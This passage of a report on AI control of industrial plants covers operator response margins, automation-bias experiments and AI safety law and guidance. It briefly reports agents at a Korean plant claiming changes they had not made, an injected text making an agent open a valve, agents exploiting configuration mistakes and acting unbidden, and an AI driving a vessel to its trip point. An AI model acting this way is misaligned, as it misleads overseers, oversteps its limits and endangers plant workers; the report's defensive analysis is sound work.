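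Bridges and colleagues want more margin than the basic formula gives. After the alarm, they usually allow the operator at most half the process safety time to respond. They also want that allowance to exceed 5 minutes for a response from the control room and 10 minutes for one out in the plant. For the first vessel, half the process safety time is 6 minutes, and the operator needs 4 minutes 30 seconds. If the operator had to walk 5 minutes to a hand valve, the response would finish only 30 seconds before the contents started to decompose and would fail their test.

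This rule also limits how hot the AI may run the vessel. At 120°C, the process safety time falls to 8 minutes and the operator's allowance to 4. The allowance must be more than 5 minutes, which requires a process safety time of more than 10, so the AI's highest setpoint must stay below 110°C. An owner who wants to run at 120°C for the extra efficiency needs an automatic trip.

Instrumentation Tools' *Interlock System Response Time*, from an online engineering forum, suggests a similar margin for automatic protection. When the pressure in the second vessel reaches the trip point, the trip has 25 seconds left and needs 11, just under half. If wear slowed the valve from 8 seconds to 20, the trip would finish with 2 seconds to spare. Technicians should therefore time the valve during tests as well as check that it closes.

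### How much credit a person deserves

The usual one-in-ten failure rate for operators is a PFD of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues accept that figure without further calculation only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and clear instructions, can respond alone, and gets feedback showing whether the action worked. Claiming even 0.1 for the operator in the 12-minute example therefore requires a calculation or drill records.

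By the standard calculation, about 30 successful drills in a row would support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below 0.1 with 95% confidence. A unit with ten operators who each practise once a year would need three years to complete them. Operators will probably also perform better in a drill they expect than on an ordinary night shift.

The independence rule for protection layers applies to people too. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator for correcting their own error, because the tiredness or misunderstanding that caused it may persist. An operator who approved an AI's bad command should therefore not count as the safeguard against it. The same applies to an operator whose only diagnosis comes from the AI that sent the command, especially since agents at the Korean dry-room plant reported changes they had not made.

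The three work for a consultancy that advises plants on such analyses, and argue that companies use human response too little. Other engineers are more worried. *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that late or incorrect responses have contributed to a disproportionate share of process safety incidents.

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why automation makes it harder for people to step in when it fails. Designers automate what they can and leave the remaining tasks to operators. Operators then have to watch for rare failures, but people struggle to stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a screen where little happens. They also have to take over in unusual conditions, using skills they seldom practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation,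 which hardly ever needs a person, may need the most investment in operator training. Her argument drew on industrial experience and research on attention, and predates modern AI.

### What recent experiments found

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this idea with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft that might come too close to each other, and the student decided what to do. For the other half, it moved the aircraft itself. In both groups, the automation missed 6 of 30 such conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve.

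Students with the more capable automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed, though the share they resolved did not differ significantly between the groups. That delay hardly matters when 12 minutes are available, but it takes up almost a third of the time when only 40 seconds are. Automation that fails one time in five keeps people alert, whereas a plant's AI might work for months between failures, so the delay there could be much longer.

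*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) studied AI advice in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It analysed the results of 87 of the 92 people recruited, who were mostly chemical engineering students. The first group had a basic alarm system. The second also had alarm prioritisation, the third had on-screen procedures as well, and the fourth had all of these plus an AI that detected faults early and suggested a short list of steps. Each person faced a failed pressure control, a failed nitrogen supply and an overheating reactor with a flood of alarms.

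People with the AI reacted to the two simpler faults and recovered from them faster than people without it. They also had fewer alarms. During the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not control the reactor significantly better. The AI did not significantly reduce the share of people who failed to keep the plant within its limits in any of the three scenarios. It therefore made people faster at problems that most of them could probably have solved anyway. None of the scenarios tested what happens when the AI's advice is wrong.

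Alarm prioritisation seemed to help more during the flood. People who had it made fewer errors than those with the basic system, although their settings deviated more from the written procedure. The result is tentative because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance.

Experienced operators might behave differently from students. *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment with 41 people, 33 of them licensed nuclear operators, who worked in teams of two or three on a simulated leak in a reactor's steam generator. Sensors tracked their eye movements and stress, and questionnaires measured how well they understood the situation. The experiment was meant to develop a way of measuring that understanding, so it does not show whether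 AI advice helps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence on routine approval from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Control-room operators face higher stakes and are better trained, but they face the same temptation if they can approve with one click and must write an explanation to refuse.

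### Keeping people able to take over

The simplest way to keep operators from approving proposals out of habit is to ask for fewer approvals and make refusing as easy as accepting. An owner can also check whether operators are still paying attention by occasionally inserting an obviously bad proposal that cannot reach the equipment and recording who rejects it. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

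The AI needs a limit on which alarms it may announce, so that it doesn't overload operators. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise comparing an AI's false alarms with how often real faults occur. For example, an AI might check a machine every hour, detect 99% of faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of checks. If a real fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, there will be about ten false alarms for each real one. Operators will reasonably start to doubt the AI, despite its 99% detection rate. The owner could require confirmation from a second sensor, or send uncertain warnings to the maintenance team instead of the control room.

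Clear instructions help too, but perhaps less than engineers expect. Bridges and colleagues recommend a troubleshooting guide for each alarm that an operator can open with one click. In the formaldehyde experiment, people with on-screen procedures responded faster than those with paper ones in the simplest scenario, but they did not make significantly fewer errors in any scenario.

The usual remedy for skill loss is practice. Bridges and colleagues recommend initially training every operator on every shift, including those who cover holidays and illness, and then giving them regular refreshers. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest teaching staff to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. These recommendations rest mainly on professional experience, and the experiments above did not test them.

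Owners can also run the plant without the AI on a regular schedule. Operators then practice controlling the plant themselves while nothing is wrong, and engineers find out whether the fallback controller still works. If an AI saves 9% of the energy, as at the university chiller plant, turning it off one day a month reduces the saving to about 8.7%.

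## Laws and official guidance

Few laws require owners to keep a fallback controller for an AI or to practise running the plant without the AI. Governments have mostly issued non-binding guidance on AI that controls equipment. The binding rules cover narrower subjects, such as the safety components of machines, and some of the most useful are older laws that do not mention AI.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

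The fullest guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) comes from CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies. The US National Security Agency, one of the partners, announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The guidance advises owners to assess whether AI suits their needs and to consider established alternatives before newer AI products.

The guidance's strongest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). The agencies reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that it can invent plausible but false data. They define safety as functional safety but do not define a safety decision. A model that closes a shutdown valve clearly makes one, but the owner has to judge whether a model that tells an operator which of 50 alarms to read first does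 too.

The agencies also advise owners to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, because of the safety risks and because AI may respond too slowly, but they do not ban it. Elsewhere they set conditions for AI that updates control logic, so they expect some owners to allow such updates. In its summary, NSA asks for a person only in "critical decisions", which would let an AI make small setpoint changes alone.

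The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back into the plant. They recommend one-way transfer of data to business networks, through an intermediate store that staff can audit. An owner who wants the AI to write setpoints has to depart from the preferred design and should be able to explain why the benefit justifies doing so.

Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies suggest contract terms that let the operator control when AI features are on, and they suggest asking the supplier whether the product can run without constant access to the supplier's cloud. They also want logs to record the AI under its own identity.

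The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and does not override existing law. It also does not ban AI from any specific system, such as fire alarms or burner controls. An owner can still make the relevant parts binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract, and a court or insurer might use the document as evidence of what a careful owner would have done.

### Two American guides from 2026

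CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with four other US departments and agencies. Much of the guide applies to an AI's access, though it does not address AI. "Zero trust" means not trusting a user or device merely because it is already inside the network. The guide recommends separating control systems from safety systems and setting read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. These permissions are finer than BACnet's standard ones, which cover a whole controller.

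CISA recommends requiring a second proof of identity before anyone changes the logic or built-in software of critical equipment. It notes that plants often use physical access as the second proof, which an AI agent with a stolen password cannot provide.

The guide calls emergency access for people "non-negotiable". Security controls must not keep an operator from equipment during an emergency, so plants need documented procedures and perhaps emergency-only ("break-glass") accounts that expire quickly and log their use in detail. If an intruder reaches a safety network, the guide suggests that shutting the plant down early may mean that lost production is the only damage. The same reasoning would apply to an AI found writing to that network, except where the equipment has to keep running to stay safe.

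*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. One of its examples is an agent moving physical actuators without authorisation.

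NIST, NSA and CISA advise giving agents only the access they need, routing network traffic through a monitored gateway with a strict allowlist, and building ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration mistakes often. The agencies also advise against using AI to test defences where an action outside the test could harm critical systems, which supports running such tests on a spare controller.

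Under the agencies' definition, if an attacker inserts text that makes an agent open a valve, the agent's action is treated as instructed, so it does not by itself count as a control incident. The plant's own incident plan should cover both this case and control incidents, since the valve could open in either. Terminating the agent does not close the valve, so the plan also has to specify who or what will bring the equipment to its safe state.

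### What Europe counts as a safety component

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main technical duties apply only to "high-risk" AI. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), AI is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. The firm says AI is also high-risk if its use is listed in the act's Annex III, unless the system poses no significant risk of harm.

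Point 2 of Annex III to the EU AI Act lists as high-risk AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include office building ventilation or typical chemical plants.

Recital 55 of the EU AI Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. On this reading, the act covers an AI that monitors water for dangerous pressure more clearly than one that runs the pumps, even though an error in running the pumps could burst a pipe.

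The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. AI used solely for the non-safety aspects of purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component. The supplier determines what the AI is for, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component, even if the supplier labels it an optimiser.

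It can still be hard to tell which rule applies. For example, a supplier might sell waterworks an AI that adjusts the chlorine dose to save chemicals, but a wrong dose could make people ill. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI in critical infrastructure must directly protect its physical integrity to count, which excludes functions that only inform or optimise. That favours the supplier, whose AI is meant to optimise chemical use, but the draft predates the July amendment.

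The supplier's argument is much stronger if an independent analyser can shut off the water before a bad dose reaches anyone, because a failure of the AI would then be unlikely to hurt people. This reasoning would match good engineering, but the amended definition does not mention independent protection, so relying on that protection to fall outside the definition is a legal risk. If the analyser used AI to decide when to close the valve, that AI would be a safety component under any reading of the definition.

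An AI system can still be high-risk under the act when a person is in the loop. The act exempts some AI that only does preparatory work, but Cuatrecasas notes that a system producing a specific recommendation does not qualify. An AI safety monitor that recommends shutting a gas main would not be exempt just because an operator closes the valve.

### Human oversight and the new dates

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The owner must assign this oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. An owner that builds an AI for its own use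 also takes on the supplier's duties.

The article does not require a person to approve each command. It also leaves the designer to handle the hardest case, in which a failure happens too quickly for a stop button to help, such as a vessel bursting in 40 seconds. The stop applies only to the AI, so a cooling pump can and should keep running under local control afterwards.

The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for products.

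| AI system | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Safety component in water, gas, heating or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a lift, gas appliance or pressure vessel that needs third-party assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in machinery | Equivalent duties under the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
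| Intended for public authorities and already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception for existing systems covers every unit of the same type and model, including those not yet sold. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties. A significant design change ends the exception, but neither the rule nor its explanation makes clear whether retraining counts as one. The answer could determine whether the law applies to a controller that retrains every day.

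The European Union said it delayed the duties because the technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Without them, suppliers would not have known what they had to prove. As a result, an owner buying a high-risk system in 2026 gets no assurance from this part of the act and has to ask for the evidence in the contract.

### Machines that keep learning

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers can certify many other machines themselves. It is less clear whether a model that stopped learning before it was sold counts as self-evolving.

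The regulation also requires control systems to keep a machine that learns within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if the change could create a hazard.

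Of the rules in these laws, that last one comes closest to creating a never-writable class. It applies based on consequences, so it covers a robot's speed limit as well as its emergency stop. It also binds the manufacturer at the design stage, when separating the two is easiest.

The rule applies less widely once the machine is in use. An owner who connects an outside AI to a finished machine takes on the manufacturer's duties only if this is a "substantial modification". Broadly, the change must be one the manufacturer did not plan for, create a hazard or increase a risk, and require significant new protection. Connecting an AI that only adjusts a conveyor's speed within its original range would probably not qualify, even if it makes the guards' interlocks activate more often.

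Until July 2026, AI safety components in machinery were due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amendments took machinery out of most of the AI Act to avoid overlapping rules. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, this does not remove the protection, because the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime.

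The legal treatment of lifts, gas appliances and pressure equipment did not change, so an AI flame safeguard and an AI that stops a robot will be subject to different laws. A factory that uses both will need to know which certificate covers each system.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, in April 2025. The act mainly limits government restrictions on owning and using computers. Any restriction on lawful private use must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

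The bill also covered AI in critical infrastructure. As introduced, it required whoever deployed the AI to be able to disable it and return control to people within a reasonable time, and to have a tested plan for running the facility without AI. The enacted version dropped both duties. It instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

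Summaries based on the first version therefore overstate the law. The act does not require the policy to include a way to switch the AI off, though a sensible policy would. The deployer may also write the policy after the AI is in use, which is late for a system that could cause an accident on its first day. The act appears to set no specific penalty for having no policy.

Montana's right to compute could affect any future limit there, because an agency keeping AI out of certain plant systems might have to show that its rule was narrow and necessary. Preventing deaths is surely a compelling interest, so a ban on AI that can disable a pressure trip would have a good chance of surviving a challenge. A broader ban, such as one on all AI in water treatment, would be harder to defend.

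### Rules for American reactors

Nuclear power has much stricter rules, most of which predate modern AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's long-standing regulations (10 CFR 50.54) allow only licensed operators to manipulate the controls that directly affect a reactor's power, and require one to be present at the controls whenever the reactor is running. Other equipment that could affect the power level may operate only with a licensed operator's knowledge and consent.

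These rules allow automation, and some reactors already move control rods automatically under approved designs. The barrier to a new AI is the rule on changes (10 CFR 50.59), which requires a plant to get the commission's approval before a change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or of a malfunction in important safety equipment, or that could produce a new kind of accident. An owner who cannot estimate how often a learned model will fail would struggle to show that the increase is minimal.

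The commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI distinguishes levels of autonomy, from AI that gives people insight to AI that decides without human intervention. In 2024 the commission and the Canadian and British nuclear regulators published a paper asking developers to consider both how autonomous an AI is and how serious its failure would be. Neither document bans AI from control. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to overhaul its regulations, so plants should check the current wording.

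### How the instruments compare

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has a process safety management standard (29 CFR 1910.119) for sites with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, the owner must consider the effect on safety and authorise the change in writing. Giving an AI write access to a reactor's cooling valve is such a change, even though the standard does not mention AI.

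| Instrument | Systems covered | Limit on AI control | Duty to allow override | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC | AI in OT | Advises against language models for safety decisions, and limits control without a person | Recommends fallback to conventional or manual control | None |
| Zero-trust guide from CISA | Access to OT | Nothing specific to AI | Recommends emergency access for people | None |
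| Incident practices from NIST, NSA and CISA | Highly capable AI agents | Recommends minimal access and allowlists | Recommends means to terminate agents | None |
| European Union AI Act | High-risk AI, including some safety components | Allowed under conditions | Yes, including a stop | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| European Union Machinery Regulation | Machines and their safety components | Allowed under conditions | People must always be able to correct the machine | Authorities can restrict or recall products; national penalties |
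| Montana's act | Critical infrastructure controlled by AI | Requires a risk policy | None in the enacted text | No specific penalty |
| US reactor rules | Nuclear power plants | Safety review of changes, and approval for significant ones | A licensed operator at the controls | Inspections, fines and shutdown orders |
| OSHA's standard | Sites with large amounts of hazardous chemicals | Safety review of changes | Nothing specific to AI | Inspections and fines |

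The two American laws that regulate plants most directly were written without AI in mind, so an owner who reads only the new AI rules could miss the strictest duties. The documents that discuss AI in plants most fully are not enforceable.

### What none of them covers

None of these instruments lists the industrial systems an AI may not write to. Building codes come closer to doing so for fire equipment, but only while its emergency function is active. Almost nothing in the table would cover the fan and dampers on floor 8. An office building is not critical infrastructure under the AI Act, and the energy software's purpose is optimisation.

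Laws and official guidance also give little attention to ordinary control. The AI that took a pressure vessel to its trip point five times a year disabled nothing, but it made a rupture much more likely. A review under OSHA's standard might catch this risk when the owner first installs the AI, if the reviewers look for it. It would be less likely to catch a gradual change caused by retraining, unless the owner treats each new model as a change to the process.

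Rules about AI control may not apply to coding agents either. An agent that drafts a PLC program does not run in the plant, and once an engineer loads the program, it is ordinary software. The most likely safeguard is again the owner's review of changes.

Regulators will also learn little from near misses. The AI Act requires suppliers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but a truck hitting an empty excavator would probably not count as one. The American incident practices define near misses, but reporting under them is voluntary. A duty to report how often an AI triggers a safety system would add little work, because plants should already be counting this, and it would give regulators evidence that suppliers don't currently have to publish.

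### A legal list or a separate assessment for each plant

A legislature could close some of these gaps by listing systems that AI may not control. Inspectors could quickly check a system against the list, and a small waterworks would not need a specialist to interpret it. A list would also protect the public from bad risk calculations, such as the fuel-tank estimates that differed by a factor of tens of thousands.

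A law that lists systems by name would miss dangerous points outside those systems, as an owner's own list can. It could also forbid a camera that stops a press when the light curtain fails to detect someone.

The joint guidance uses a broad definition of AI from US federal law, under which CISA and ASD's ACSC count fixed PLC logic and some safety instrumented systems as AI. A statute that used this definition to ban AI from safety functions could outlaw the conventional trips it was meant to protect.

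Case-by-case assessment avoids these mistakes, and it can be strict, as the reactor rules show. But the nuclear regulator has inspectors at every operating plant and can refuse a change before it happens. Few authorities could supervise a shopping centre's chillers that closely. Without that supervision, the owner or supplier assesses its own system and has a financial reason to find it safe.

The better law would contain a short prohibition and require assessment of other uses of AI. Under the prohibition, an AI could start a safety function but could not prevent, delay, bypass or alter one. This would cover the smoke-control fan's speed cap, the hidden alarm and the trip setting that changes with a recipe, without naming them. The law would have to define "AI" as learned models and the software they direct, so that fixed trip logic stays legal. Regulators could grant exemptions once the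 new technical standards make it possible to prove that a learned model is reliable enough.

Some decisions would still need a hazard analysis, such as whether an AI may shut down equipment that must keep running and how close to a limit it may operate. Owners who already follow the joint guidance would have little to change. The main cost would fall on owners whose AI shares a controller with a safety function, who also have the most reason to separate the two. An inspector could check compliance by having the owner send a few forbidden commands to a spare controller.
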